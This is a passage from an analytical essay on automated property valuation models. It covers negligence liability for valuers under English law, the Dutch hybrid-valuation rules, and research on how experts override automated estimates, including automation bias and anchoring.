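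Two sets of buyers had signed forms disclaiming liability, but both won their claims. The Law Lords held that a valuer of a modest home owes the buyer a duty of care if the valuer knows that the buyer will probably rely on the valuation without getting another. Lord Templeman said that 90% of buyers did this. The disclaimers failed because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 required them to be reasonable, and it was not reasonable to leave buyers of cheap houses with the loss. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now applies a fairness test to notices aimed at consumers, so a disclaimer about "AI-generated figures" would meet a similar obstacle today.

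The duty has limits. The Law Lords left open whether it applies to industrial property, large blocks of flats and very expensive houses. In Maitland Chambers' *Emmet Thomas Scullion v Bank Of Scotland Plc (T/A Colleys)* (2011), the buyer was an investor whose flat would not let for the rent the valuer had predicted. The trial judge extended the duty to him, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Mills & Reeve's *Smith v Bush* describes *Scullion* as the well-known example of a limit on a rule that has otherwise been challenged very little.

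An employee can owe this duty personally, as the Court of Appeal decided in *Merrett v Babb* (2001). Mr Babb was the salaried manager of a valuation firm's Plymouth branch. In June 1992 he valued a house in Falmouth at £47,500, for a fee of £70, and failed to report properly on cracks caused by settlement. The firm's owner later went bankrupt, and the trustee in bankruptcy cancelled the firm's indemnity insurance. Miss Merrett, who had bought the house with her mother, sued Mr Babb himself and won £14,500 plus interest, which he had no insurance to cover.

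The building society had removed Mr Babb's name and his firm's from the buyers' copy of the report, so the buyers did not know who he was. Two of the three judges thought this made no difference, because the buyers had relied on whichever professional inspected the house. Mr Babb had also signed the original with his own name and qualifications, knowing that the buyers would rely on it. The third judge would have held only the firm liable. He warned that if Mr Babb lost, employees like him should consider whether they needed their own insurance.

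The RICS rule that a named surveyor must accept responsibility for each reliance decision therefore did not create personal liability, but it makes the responsible person easier to identify. A salaried valuer who approves model outputs at a desk is in much the same position as Mr Babb, but has less opportunity to notice cracks in the property.

### The margin around the correct value

Valuers can disagree without either being careless, so the courts allow a margin, or "bracket", around the figure they consider correct. Most judges start from the percentages in the High Court's *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels Ltd* (2010), a dispute about four hotels that the valuers won because their figures fell within 10%. Mr Justice Coulson drew these margins from earlier cases:

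| Property | Margin either side of the correct value |
|---|---|
| Standard home | May be as low as 5% |
| One-off property | Usually 10% |
| Property with exceptional features | 15%, or more in an appropriate case |

These are guides, not legal limits. The Court of Appeal held in *Rowland Phillip Bratt v Nigel Lawson Jones* (2025) that the width of the bracket is a question of fact, which the judge decides on the evidence in each case. That evidence normally comes from other valuers.

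A 5% margin is tight for an AVM. If errors follow a bell curve with the 8% forecast standard deviation used in earlier examples, about 53% of a model's estimates will miss the sale price by more than 5%. The model's true record would be somewhat better, because sale prices are themselves scattered around whatever a court would call the correct value. Even so, a valuer who accepted every output would often be outside the 5% margin for standard homes. Mondaq's *If others are doing it does that make it ok* describes a case against the valuation firm E.Surv in which two ordinary properties show the size of error that leads to litigation. The firm valued a flat in Birmingham at £227,995 when the correct figure was £204,658 (11% too high), and a house in Whitstable at £295,000 when the correct figure was £260,000 (13% too high).

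In *Bratt*, the Court of Appeal confirmed that a claimant who proves that a figure is outside the bracket must also prove that no respectable body of valuers would have accepted the valuer's practice. This is the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 medical case. A figure outside the bracket is a sign that something may have gone wrong, but the burden of proof stays with the claimant. The judges gave the example of a valuer who was entitled to rely on someone else's information that turned out to be inaccurate.

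A valuer might argue that an AVM's output falls within that example because it is information from a third party. The argument could work for a single fact, such as a floor area in an official record that nobody had reason to doubt. It is much weaker for the value itself, which is the opinion the client pays the valuer to form.

### Two outputs accepted unread

For example, a court might put the correct value of a standard house at 300,000. With a margin of 5%, the bracket runs from 285,000 to 315,000. The house measures 85 square metres, but the model's records list it as 100. Because the model adds 3,000 for each square metre, the error raises its valuation to 345,000. The valuer reads only the total and signs.

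The figure is 15% too high, which is far outside the bracket. Given the professional standards on model outputs, it would be hard to find a respectable body of valuers who sign those outputs unread. The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the loss. Here it did, because anyone who compared the recorded area with the house would have seen the mistake. If the model had gone wrong for a reason no competent check could reveal, the valuer's failure to check would still be a disciplinary matter but would not have caused the loss.

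A buyer who paid 345,000 for a house that should have been valued at 300,000 has lost 45,000. The valuer cannot reduce this to 30,000 by arguing that a careful colleague might have said 315,000. Lord Hoffmann rejected that argument in the House of Lords' *SAAMCO* decision of 1996, because the best estimate of what a careful valuer would have reported is the middle of the range. The same decision limits what a lender can recover. If the lender advanced 310,500 on the house and sold it after a default for 240,000 in a falling market, it would lose 70,500, but the valuer would owe no more than the 45,000 overvaluation.

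Now suppose the records overstate the area by only four square metres. The output is 312,000, and the valuer again signs it without reading it. The conduct is just as bad, but the claim will probably fail under current law because the figure is inside the bracket.

*Bratt* involved a far larger sum but had much the same result. Mr Jones valued a development site in Oxfordshire at £4,075,000, and the trial judge put the correct value at £4,746,860. The judge was inclined to find that Mr Jones had been negligent in how he treated certain building costs, and that this had cost the landowner £495,000. But the landowner recovered nothing, because the valuation was 14.15% too low and the judge had allowed a margin of up to 15%.

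The appeal judges openly doubted the rule that a figure inside the bracket defeats the claim, but upheld the decision because they considered themselves bound by an earlier case. Gregson (2026), in *Negligent Valuations and the Margin for Error*, argues that they were right to doubt the rule and could have gone further, since the earlier court had not needed it to reach its decision. He writes that a client would rightly object to a valuer who "picked a number out of a hat", even if the number fell within the bracket. He also finds it arbitrary that a penny can decide whether a careless valuer pays. He concedes that the rule offers some certainty, but notes that the parties can still dispute the correct value and the width of the margin, as they did in *Bratt*.

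Gregson's argument is the stronger one, and his objection applies especially to model outputs. A valuer who signs a valuation of 312,000 without reading it gives the lender almost nothing it could not have bought from the software company for less. If the Supreme Court removes the rule, that valuer could owe 12,000.

In the case that bound the judges in *Bratt*, a valuer was liable for failing to warn a client that one of his figures was less reliable than usual, whether or not the final valuation was acceptable. A valuer who passes on 312,000 without mentioning a very poor confidence score might be liable on the same basis, if the lender can show that a warning would have changed its decision. RICS can discipline the valuer in either example, whatever the size of the error, because its rules concern the missing judgement.

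A valuer who argues for a wider margin may not gain much. If the house were unusual enough to justify a 10% margin, the top of the bracket would be 330,000, still below the output of 345,000. At 15%, the top of the bracket would equal the output.

### Who ends up paying

The claimant normally pursues the valuer's firm, which is liable for its employees and has insurance. Whether the firm can then recover the money from the model's supplier depends largely on the contract between them. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) makes the same point about hospitals, whose recovery from a developer depends on the indemnities in the supply contract.

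Suppose that in the 345,000 example the supplier has capped its liability at the annual licence fee of 6,000, and the firm's insurance policy has an excess of 10,000. The firm pays the first 10,000 of the buyer's loss and the insurer pays the other 35,000. Together they can recover at most 6,000 from the supplier, even though the supplier's data contained the wrong floor area. The firm could ask a court to strike down the cap as unreasonable, but judges are less willing to do so for a business that agreed to the term than for a home buyer who had no choice.

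There are other ways to hold the supplier liable, but none is easy. Whittaker reports the UKJT's view that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for careless work, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually is not. An AVM is very narrowly targeted, but a buyer who sues the supplier directly must show that it owed a duty to someone it had no dealings with. The firm can also claim a contribution from the supplier under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the supplier would have been liable to the buyer for the same damage, and the supply contract may exclude such claims.

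Strict product liability, which does not depend on fault, is of little use here. Mills & Reeve explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software. The Law Commission plans to review this, but the Act compensates people for injury and damaged property, so extending it to software would not by itself help someone who overpaid for a sound house.

Professional indemnity insurance usually covers claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the firm did the work. Mr Babb had no cover because the firm's insurance ended in September 1994, more than two years after his report, and Miss Merrett did not sue until November 1997. Valuers who leave a firm, or whose firm closes, need "run-off" cover for claims made later.

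AVMs make the insurance problem worse because one fault can affect many valuations, whereas an appraiser who misjudges one house has probably made one mistake. A model that overvalues loft conversions does so every time, and forty overvaluations of 45,000 add up to 1.8 million. If the policy treats them as a single claim because they share a cause, and limits each claim to 1 million, the firm must pay the other 800,000 itself. A firm that has moved from inspecting homes to reviewing model outputs also needs to tell its insurer, which can reduce or refuse payment if the firm fails to disclose a material change in the risk.

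### Do the reasons for the rule hold up?

Parliament could make lenders or software suppliers pay for bad valuations instead of valuers, so the case for a responsible valuer has to rest on something the valuer adds.

The most obvious argument for keeping a named person liable is that they may know the property first-hand. The surveyor in *Smith* had seen that the chimney breasts were missing. No sales file would have recorded this, and only someone inside the house could have followed it up. Liability gives that person a reason to climb into the loft. But a valuer who reviews outputs at a desk may have only the same records as the model. For such valuations, this is a stronger argument for sending somebody to the house than for making the reviewer liable.

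The risk of having to compensate the buyer also seems to give a valuer a good reason to refuse a client's preferred figure, and one that the client will understand. Independence is a weaker argument for keeping a named person liable. Valuers are supposed to be independent of the lender, whose staff may want the loan to go through, but the lender chooses them, pays them and can stop sending them work. A model's valuations don't depend on the prospect of future work, although the lender chooses the model too and may prefer one that tends to value high. English law has never placed much weight on independence, since Mr Lee was employed by the lender and still owed the Harrises a duty.

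A named person can also be questioned and, if necessary, punished. Mr Jones had to explain in court why he had treated the building costs as he did, though the judge said he needed to be careful about accepting an explanation given years after the event. Software can be easier to examine later. If the supplier has kept the old version and its inputs, an expert can run it again with a different floor area and see what changes, and the UKJT expects experts in AI cases to run this kind of test. A valuer who accepted an output unread cannot explain it, but can explain the decision to rely on it, especially if there is a written record from the time. The threat of losing a licence may also make a valuer more careful. It has no such effect on a program, though fines and damages can influence the company that sells it.

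The remaining argument is that without a named valuer, nobody could be held responsible for a wrong valuation. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was writing about machines that learn, whose behaviour neither the maker nor the user can fully predict, so that it seems unfair to blame either. For home buyers the gap would be practical, because the valuer is often the only person they can realistically sue. They have no contract with the model's supplier, product liability does not help them, and under the reasoning in *Smith* a lender does not assume responsibility for a valuation merely by obtaining it and passing it on.

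The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes the most serious objection to filling the gap in this way. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision. The car part protects the driver, whereas the operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the public blame fell on operators who suddenly had to deal with confusing information from systems they had limited control over.

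Unlike those operators, a valuer faces no emergency, can reject the output or decline the job, and is not liable under the *Bolam* test for errors that a competent colleague would also have missed. These advantages do a good deal to protect a partner who chooses the firm's software and sets its workload, but less to protect an employee who must clear a daily queue using a model that someone else selected. If such employees seldom catch errors, which the evidence on overrides would have to establish, their signatures mainly determine who takes the blame. *Merrett* shows how badly this can turn out, since Mr Babb had no control over whether his employer stayed solvent or kept its insurance.

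Elish's argument suggests that liability should depend on control, so the firm that sets the pace of work, the lender that insists on a particular model and the supplier that knows the model's weaknesses should each bear part of the loss. It does not show that a valuer who signs a valuation without reading it should escape liability. English law already allows some of this sharing. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence, and Mishcon de Reya note that a claimant's own carelessness can reduce its damages, which could include a lender's carelessness in supplying a faulty model. The supplier is the hardest to hold liable because it writes the contract.

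Another complaint is that the rule protects valuers' incomes. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that members of an occupation are usually the ones who press for licensing, and that licensing keeps out competitors. Valuers' organisations have an interest in a rule that a figure only becomes a valuation once a valuer has considered it. In Britain the rule gives them limited protection, because it controls whether a figure can be called a valuation, not whether lenders can use it, and large lenders already use AVMs for many of their loans. The complaint is stronger in the United States, where federal law requires an appraisal by a licensed or certified person for some loans.

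If a supplier offered buyers an insurer-backed guarantee to pay for any overvaluation above 5%, buyers would be better protected than they are now, because they would not have to prove negligence. If the only purpose of keeping a named valuer liable were compensation, there would then be no good reason to require the valuer's signature as well. The valuer is worth paying for when they might find a problem, such as a missing chimney breast, before the buyer commits, and that depends on whether they have the time and access to look.

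## The Dutch hybrid valuation, where the valuer can only approve or reject

In the earlier example, a valuer reported 270,000 for a flat after correcting the model's floor area and deducting the cost of a roof repair. In a Dutch hybrid valuation, the valuer would not have visited the flat and could only have approved or rejected the model's 300,000. If the valuer had rejected it, the borrower would have had to get a full valuation.

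The Netherlands began to allow model-only valuations in 2016, for loans of up to 90% of the home's value, and until mid-2021 some borrowers needed no valuer. *Op waarde geschat* (Elsenburg, Verheuvel and colleagues, 2024), which two ministries commissioned to evaluate the valuers' register NRVT, reports that about fifteen lenders accepted model-only valuations.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets common standards for bank supervision in the EU, ended this for banks with its guidelines of 29 May 2020 on granting and monitoring loans. Under the general rule in paragraph 209, as summarised in NRVT's *Reglement Hybride waardering* (2024), a bank should normally have a full valuation when a customer takes out, refinances or changes a mortgage. Paragraph 210 allows an exception for homes in well-developed and mature property markets. *Reactie van de Nederlandse Vereniging van Banken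 op NRVT bureauwaardering woonruimte* (2021), by the Dutch banks' association NVB, describes the exception as a model value that a valuer, inside or outside the bank, assesses, evaluates and approves.

National supervisors may depart from EBA guidelines if they explain why, and two members of parliament wanted the Netherlands to seek an exemption. In *Vragen van de leden Koerhuis en Van der Linde*, finance minister Hoekstra (2021) replied that the decision belonged to the European Central Bank and the Dutch central bank, which both intended to apply the guidelines. On 30 June 2021, Dutch banks therefore had to stop granting mortgages on model outputs alone. The guidelines aim to prevent bad loans from building up at banks. Hoekstra expected a valuer's check to make the figures more reliable, but said it was too early to be certain and that he knew of no study comparing the reliability of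 full valuations and model outputs.

### Two rival products

NRVT set up a steering group in 2020 to design a hybrid valuation that everyone could use. The banks wanted the valuer to approve or reject a single model output. The valuers' trade bodies preferred the valuer to consult one or two model reports and then set the value personally. NVB objected that paragraph 210 asked valuers to sign off a value, not determine one, and that a second model would only add to the borrower's costs. It also opposed the exclusion of apartments, the rule that valuers work in areas they know, and how much individual justification valuers would have to write.

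According to a minister's answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, the talks failed mainly because the sides disagreed about how valuers should prove local knowledge and which types of home should qualify. Each side then launched its own product. The model supplier Calcasa, the bank ING and a group of valuers called De Taxatheek developed the *desktoptaxatie* (desktop valuation). Three trade bodies, NVM, VBO and VastgoedPro, launched the *bureauwaardering* (desk valuation).

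A year later, the housing minister reported on both products in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, a record of written questions and answers from July 2022. Borrowers had used the desktop valuation more than 10,000 times and the trade bodies' product about a hundred times. More than twenty lenders accepted the desktop valuation, which cost 85 euros, compared with about 30 euros for the old model-only valuation and 500 to 700 euros for a full one. The minister had no reliable price for the trade bodies' product, but Elsenburg and colleagues later put it at about 300 euros, which largely explains why so few people bought it.

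Even the successful product, the desktop valuation, was used far less than the traditional full valuation. The Netherlands recorded about 530,000 full valuations in 2021, so 10,000 desktop valuations in a year was about two for every hundred full ones. One reason was that desktop valuations were limited to loans of up to 90% of the home's value. The minister kept this limit because a valuer at a desk still can't tell whether a home is in poor repair. About 60% of first-time buyers borrowed more than 90% and had to pay for a full valuation.

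The minister attributed the 55-euro difference in price between the model output and the desktop valuation to the valuer's work. At 54 euros an hour, the rate the Finance Ministry has used to cost skilled office work, that would pay for about an hour of work, or less after overheads and profit.

### What the valuer has to check

NRVT's current regulation took effect on 1 January 2025. It follows the banks on the main point, since the valuer approves or rejects one model output and cannot change it. Under the regulation, the result is a value of the home but not a "professional valuation service", NRVT's term for a valuation under its full rules. Lenders may use it only for mortgages on homes the owner will live in, and for monitoring existing loans. The regulation excludes houseboats, caravans, national monuments, homes combined with shops, and homes that the borrower wants valued as if already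 renovated.

The valuer must reject any output that falls below a minimum accuracy, which depends on the size of the loan:

- For a loan of up to 70% of the model value, the output must have at least an 85% chance of being within 15% of the sale price.
- For a loan of more than 70% and up to 90%, it must have at least a 90% chance of being within 10%.

If errors follow a bell curve, the first requirement means a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of at most about 10.4%, and the second at most about 6.1%. The earlier estimate of 300,000, with an FSD of 8%, has about a 94% chance of being within 15% of the price but only a 79% chance of being within 10%. It therefore meets only the first requirement and would support a loan of up to 210,000.

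The loan limit protects the bank from smaller valuation errors, at least on the day it lends, and the accuracy requirement makes larger errors uncommon. Suppose a more accurate model also values a home at 300,000, and the bank lends 270,000. If the home is worth 273,000, the model was almost 10% too high, but the home still covers the loan.

The valuer may rely on the supplier's stated accuracy figure without testing it. The regulation provides for annual tests against sales the supplier has kept out of its model, and for later checks against actual prices, each with an accountant's statement. These provisions were to start only after NRVT's board decided that the details were settled.

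The valuer's remaining work concerns the individual home. The valuer must judge whether the comparable properties proposed in the model report are suitable, correct and complete. The review report must include at least three of them, with an analysis of how they relate to the model value. The valuer also assesses the information on the local market and mentions any other known circumstance that could affect the value. For a leasehold home or an apartment, the report must state what the valuer did not investigate, such as the finances of the owners' association. It must also include a warning that the model may have missed something because nobody visited the home.

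Valuers need local knowledge too, but they don't have to live or work nearby. They may acquire it by analysing data about the area, and that data may come from much the same records as the model's estimate. NRVT partly makes up for this by requiring hybrid reviewers to carry out enough physical valuations to keep their experience up to date.

The valuer must then explain the decision in their own words. If the review forms part of the supplier's report, the report needs free text fields for the valuer's analysis of the comparables, and the supplier must not fill them in. The valuer also cannot give trust in the model as the reason, for example by writing "This supplier's model is very accurate". An acceptable reason might be that three terraced houses of the same type, adjusted for one extension and one larger garden, indicate a value between 292,000 and 305,000.

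This is a better safeguard than a signature, because a valuer who has not looked at the comparables will find it hard to write anything specific about them. But a valuer can still reuse the same paragraph for every house on an estate, sometimes with good reason. The ban on ready-made text also mentions only text from the supplier, not text drafted by the valuer's own software, although the requirement to use one's own words seems to exclude that too.

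### What a yes-or-no answer hides

As an example of how the review should work, the minister told parliament that if the model has used an implausible floor area, the valuer can say that the value is too uncertain and that the home needs a full valuation. That is the valuer's only remedy, even if the right area is in a public register and correcting it would take a minute.

Smaller disagreements are more awkward. Suppose the model gives 300,000, but the valuer concludes from the comparables that 290,000 would be better. In a full valuation the valuer would report 290,000, but in a hybrid one they can only approve 300,000 or reject it, which leaves the borrower to pay six to eight times as much for a full valuation. The regulation does not specify how large the difference must be for the valuer to reject the figure. The difference hardly matters for a loan of 180,000. But a loan of 270,000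 is 90% of the model's figure and 93% of the valuer's, so approving the output lets the bank lend more than the valuer's estimate would allow.

Most valuers would probably approve the 300,000, which seems reasonable, since valuers often disagree among themselves by more than 3%. But an approval then shows only that the valuer found the figure acceptable. Counting approvals as agreement between the valuer and the model would overstate how much they agree.

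The restriction also has an advantage, because nobody can persuade the valuer to add 10,000 to the valuation so that a purchase can go ahead. Dutch central bank research found that most of the full valuations it studied came out at or above the purchase price, which gives some reason to think this protection is useful. A valuer under pressure can still approve an automated valuation that is too high.

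### Who answers for the figure

NRVT's regulation divides responsibility among the supplier, the valuer and the lender. The supplier is responsible for the model value, the comparables it proposes, the other information in its report and the stated accuracy. The valuer is responsible for assessing the value and the comparables and for approving or rejecting the output. When the review forms part of the supplier's report, that report must state that the valuer's signature covers only the review. The lender is responsible for applying the limits on loan size.

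Ministers had described the valuer's responsibility more broadly than NRVT, as covering the value itself and not just how well the valuer reviewed it. In 2021 Hoekstra told parliament that the valuer was responsible for the home's definitive value. In answers to the Tweede Kamer in 2022, the housing minister said that banks were responsible for the suitability and performance of the models, and valuers for the final valuation made using those models.

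The wording could matter in the earlier example, where a wrong floor area raised a house's valuation from 300,000 to 345,000. If the valuer could have seen the mistake by comparing the house with its neighbours, the valuer is at fault under either wording. But if the official register contains the same error and the comparables look convincing, a valuer who answers for the final value appears to be responsible for the extra 45,000. A valuer who answers only for the review has done the job properly, and the supplier is responsible for the wrong area.

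The narrower wording is fairer to a valuer who is not allowed to enter the home or change a figure. It also matches what valuers now do. The minister was speaking when NRVT's rules were still based on the trade bodies' product, in which the valuer set the value. Neither statement decides a claim for damages, because a minister's answer is not legislation and a professional register cannot decide what its members owe to borrowers who never agreed to its rules. A borrower who reads that a valuer has approved a value of 345,000 may reasonably expect the valuer to have done more than check the supplier's comparables.

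### Rejections and audits

There are no known figures on how often Dutch valuers reject a model output or how long they spend on each one. Hoekstra reported that the industry expected a hybrid valuation to take at most a day from order to delivery, but that is a poor measure of the valuer's working time. The minister's 2022 answers gave the number of desktop valuations but not the number of rejections.

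The closest available evidence to a rejection figure concerns an earlier stage. Calcasa's *Consultatiereactie Wijzigingsbesluit financiële markten 2026* (2025) says that a huge number of applications had failed to qualify since July 2021 because of the strict accuracy requirement, but does not say how many. These failures are not overrides by valuers because, as the minister had explained, the process first checks whether the model can value the home reliably enough, and only then sends the output to a valuer.

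This screening would make a low rejection rate hard to interpret. Valuers might be accepting whatever they receive, or the doubtful homes might already have been screened out. The accuracy requirement provides a rough benchmark. Suppose valuers receive 600 outputs from a model that only just meets the stricter requirement. About 60 will be more than 10% out and, if errors are symmetrical, about 30 of those will be too high. If the valuers reject 12 of the 600, they have approved at least 18 of those 30, even if every rejection was correct. The valuers would not be at fault for all of these errors, since some will come from damp or a ruined kitchen, which no desk review could reveal. But the errors would still be evidence against the idea that a valuer's approval makes the figure safe.

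The valuer's file must contain the supplier's report and the review, and NRVT can demand to see it. When a full valuation follows a rejection, it should be possible to compare its figure with the rejected one and see whether the valuer was right to object.

NRVT has audited hybrid valuations, but the results provide little evidence about how accurate they are. According to Elsenburg and colleagues, NRVT used the trade bodies' product as the starting point for its first rules, began auditing in 2022, and concluded that the rival desktop valuations did not comply. The trade bodies' product did, though there were few examples to audit. Homeowners' representatives and members of parliament complained that the rules went further than the EBA required, and NRVT eventually agreed to revise them. During the revision, it took no further action on the faults it had found in desktop valuations.

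The evaluation rated NRVT's independence from the valuers who fund it as insufficient, and cited this episode as evidence. Among the roughly 1,400 valuers who completed a survey, some who do physical inspections called desktop valuations "rubbish", and one compared them to fifth-division amateur football. Elsenburg and colleagues thought these comments showed how much the valuers disliked desktop valuations but revealed little about their quality. That seems right, but the failed audits don't show that the quality was good either. The people Elsenburg and colleagues interviewed considered disciplinary penalties in general too light to change valuers' behaviour.

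### The dispute over wider use

The government settled much of the argument in July 2026. Staatsblad's *Wijzigingsbesluit financiële markten 2026* (2026), a decree in force since 24 July, requires an expert and independent valuer to approve any model value that a lender uses for a new mortgage. The decree extends to all mortgage lenders a rule that the EBA guidelines had already imposed on banks. It also stops lenders from relying on the value that municipalities set for tax purposes, which is always at least a year old.

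The decree puts NRVT's accuracy requirements into law, and NRVT's own version was to lapse once that happened. Calcasa had asked for something looser during the consultation in early 2025:

| Loan-to-value ratio | Accuracy the decree requires | Calcasa's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 70% | 85% of values within 15% of the price | The same |
| Above 70%, up to 90% | 90% within 10% | 85% within 10% |
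| Above 90% | No hybrid valuation allowed | 90% within 10%, for loans of up to 95% or 100% |

The banks' association, the homeowners' association and the national mortgage guarantee scheme also found the requirements too strict, because they pushed many borrowers towards a much more expensive valuation. By then 42 lenders and the guarantee scheme accepted the desktop valuation, and Calcasa argued that this method had long been proven. Calcasa also pointed out that first-time buyers borrowed 92% of the home's value on average, although they often bought the standard terraced houses that models value best.

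Calcasa's best argument was that the law sets an accuracy requirement for hybrid valuations but none for full valuations, which would fail the hybrid requirement on Calcasa's reading of the central bank's research. The government accepted that the quality of full valuations needed attention. But evidence that full valuations, which cost more, are worse than people assume is a reason to improve them, and doesn't by itself make a larger loan on an uninspected home safe.

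Calcasa also made a weaker argument. The 90% limit exists because a model may overvalue a home in poor repair, and Calcasa replied that this was very unlikely to be a problem because its valuations were not too high on average. But an average can hide large errors, as in the earlier example of the loft conversions. If a model values 10 dilapidated houses 45,000 too high and 90 others 5,000 too low, its average error is zero.

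The valuers' bodies wanted stricter rules. In NVM's *Consultatiereactie Wijzigingsbesluit financiële markten 2026* (2025), written with two other organisations, they asked the government to copy NRVT's provisions on testing a model before use, checking it periodically and dealing with failures. They warned that lenders might otherwise discover too late that many valuations were unsound. They also wanted models to follow the same data rules as valuers, who must justify using a comparable sale more than two years old and may not use one more than five years old.

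The valuers' request for tests was sensible, although they have an obvious financial interest in making an 85-euro competitor harder to sell, just as Calcasa has in making it easier. The government met the request in part. A lender may use a model only if the supplier's external accountant reviews it every year and has found that it meets the accuracy requirement. If the model fails, lenders must stop using it for new mortgages, but existing loans are unaffected. The decree has no rules on the age of comparable sales, and the government declined to add any of NRVT's other provisions.

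The decree may have unintentionally weakened one safeguard. NRVT's requirement was about the chance that a particular model value was close to the price, whereas the decree's is about the share of a model's values that are close, across the country or a region. Suppose 90% of a model's valuations are of terraced houses, where it is within 10% of the price 95% of the time, and the rest are of detached houses, where it is that close only 60% of the time. Its overall score is 91.5%, so it passes. Read literally, the decree would then allow a loan of 90% on one of the detached houses, which NRVT's wording would not. The valuer could still reject the output, but would have to notice that the model was weak on detached houses.

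For full valuations, the government chose to rely on the profession. NRVT has agreed with the housing minister to set measures of the quality and accuracy of these valuations, apply them in its supervision and publish the results every two years. Comparing those results with the models' scores will need some care, because a valuer who knows the agreed price before choosing a value can come very close to it without having valued the home well.

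## How often experts override automated advice, and whether they are right to

If the Dutch register published how often valuers reject a model output, that figure would not show whether they reject the right ones. Suppose a lender sends a reviewer 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are seriously wrong. The reviewer overrides 15 of the bad outputs (30%) and 19 of the 950 good ones (2%). The override rate is 3.4%, and more than half of the overrides are mistakes. A better reviewer might override 30 bad outputs and only four good ones, and would have the same override rate.

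Whether a reviewer is worth paying depends on what each kind of error costs:

net benefit = N × [p × c × B − (1 − p) × f × H − R]

Here N is the number of outputs and p is the share that are seriously wrong. The reviewer overrides a share c of the bad outputs and a share f of the good ones. B is the saving from each bad output caught, H is the harm from each good output overridden, and R is the cost of one review.

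For a rough estimate using Dutch prices, suppose each error caught saves 10,000 euros, an unnecessary full valuation costs 600 and a review costs 55. The first reviewer saves 150,000 euros, wastes 11,400 on full valuations and costs 55,000 in fees, for a net benefit of 83,600. If the same reviewer replaced figures instead of rejecting them, and each good figure spoiled did 10,000 euros of harm, the harmful overrides would cost 190,000 euros. The lender would then be 95,000 euros worse off than if it had accepted every output. This is an argument for the Dutch rule that valuers may reject an output but not change it.

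Leaving fees aside, overriding is worthwhile only if c/f is greater than (1 − p)/p × H/B. When 5% of outputs are bad and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a bad output as a good one. The first reviewer is only 15 times as likely. If the supplier improves the model so that only 1% of outputs are bad, the threshold rises to 99, and the same reviewer makes about 20 harmful overrides for every three useful ones. A better model is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on, unless the reviewer also becomes more selective.

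Evidence about overrides is useful only if it shows which automated valuations were wrong, and surveys seldom show this. According to Property Reporter's *AI property valuations fail to reflect true value, say most estate agents* (2025), 78% of 250 agents who use the Alto software platform relied heavily on AVMs when pricing homes, although 73% did not fully trust them. Some 28% regularly adjusted the figures by £10,001 to £20,000, but the survey answers can't show whether the adjustments brought the figures closer to the eventual prices.

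### Too much trust, too little, and corrections that stop short

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. A valuer who misses a problem because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission. A valuer who approves an automated valuation of 345,000, although the plans on file show a smaller house than the software assumed, makes an error of commission. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on such tools.

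The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, where people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Seeing the same mistake repeatedly makes this worse, while giving people some control over the output reduces it. A valuer who has watched a model overvalue three loft conversions may distrust it on ordinary terraced houses, where it works well.

Anchoring pulls people's estimates towards a figure they have already seen, so it can affect even a valuer who checks the model's figure. For example, a valuer whose evidence supports 270,000 might report 285,000 after seeing the model's 300,000. In the formula, automation bias lowers the catch rate c, algorithm aversion raises the false override rate f, and anchoring reduces B because the valuer spots the error but corrects only part of it.

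De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as identifying a cockpit fault, where people can in principle discover the truth. Algorithm aversion appears more in forecasting, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Valuers do both kinds of work, since they can check a property's floor area but have to forecast its price. The same valuer could therefore easily trust the model's records too much and its estimate too little.

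### Property experts who see someone else's figure

In the classic experiment, Northcraft and Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), estate agents and students toured a house and received detailed information about it, including an asking price that varied between participants. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The agents' valuations therefore rose by about $7,400, or 41% of the $18,000 difference in asking price. This share, known as the anchoring index, was 48% for the students, so expertise helped only slightly. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% for estate agents.

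An asking price normally contains some information, since whoever set it probably knew something about the house, so it would be odd to ignore it. This is even more true of an AVM's estimate. Valuers ought to move towards a good estimate, but anchoring becomes a problem when they move just as far towards a bad one.

Valuers may resist other people's figures better than estate agents do. In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates* (1997), apprentice and expert appraisers valued vacant industrial land, some after seeing an anonymous expert's earlier valuation. *How valuers use the value opinions of others* (1997) describes evidence that experienced valuers may not be influenced by such a figure in areas they know, and a theory that they rely on it more when they are less certain about the market. If the theory is right, desk reviewers may rely on it more, because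 they may know an area only from data. But the evidence on valuers in general is divided. *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems* (Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How, 2019) cites various studies in which valuers were prone to anchoring.

Records of real appraisals suggest that the source of the figure makes a large difference. *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) examined 9 million American appraisals from 2013 to 2017. When homeowners apply to refinance, they and the loan officer estimate the home's value, and nobody is allowed to tell the appraiser the estimate. Yet about 7.5% of appraisals matched it exactly, more than coincidence or rounding could explain. The matches were concentrated among certain appraisers, and loans involving those appraisers defaulted slightly more often. The paper also cites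 research showing that in home purchases, where the appraiser knows the agreed price, over 90% of appraisals come out at or above it.

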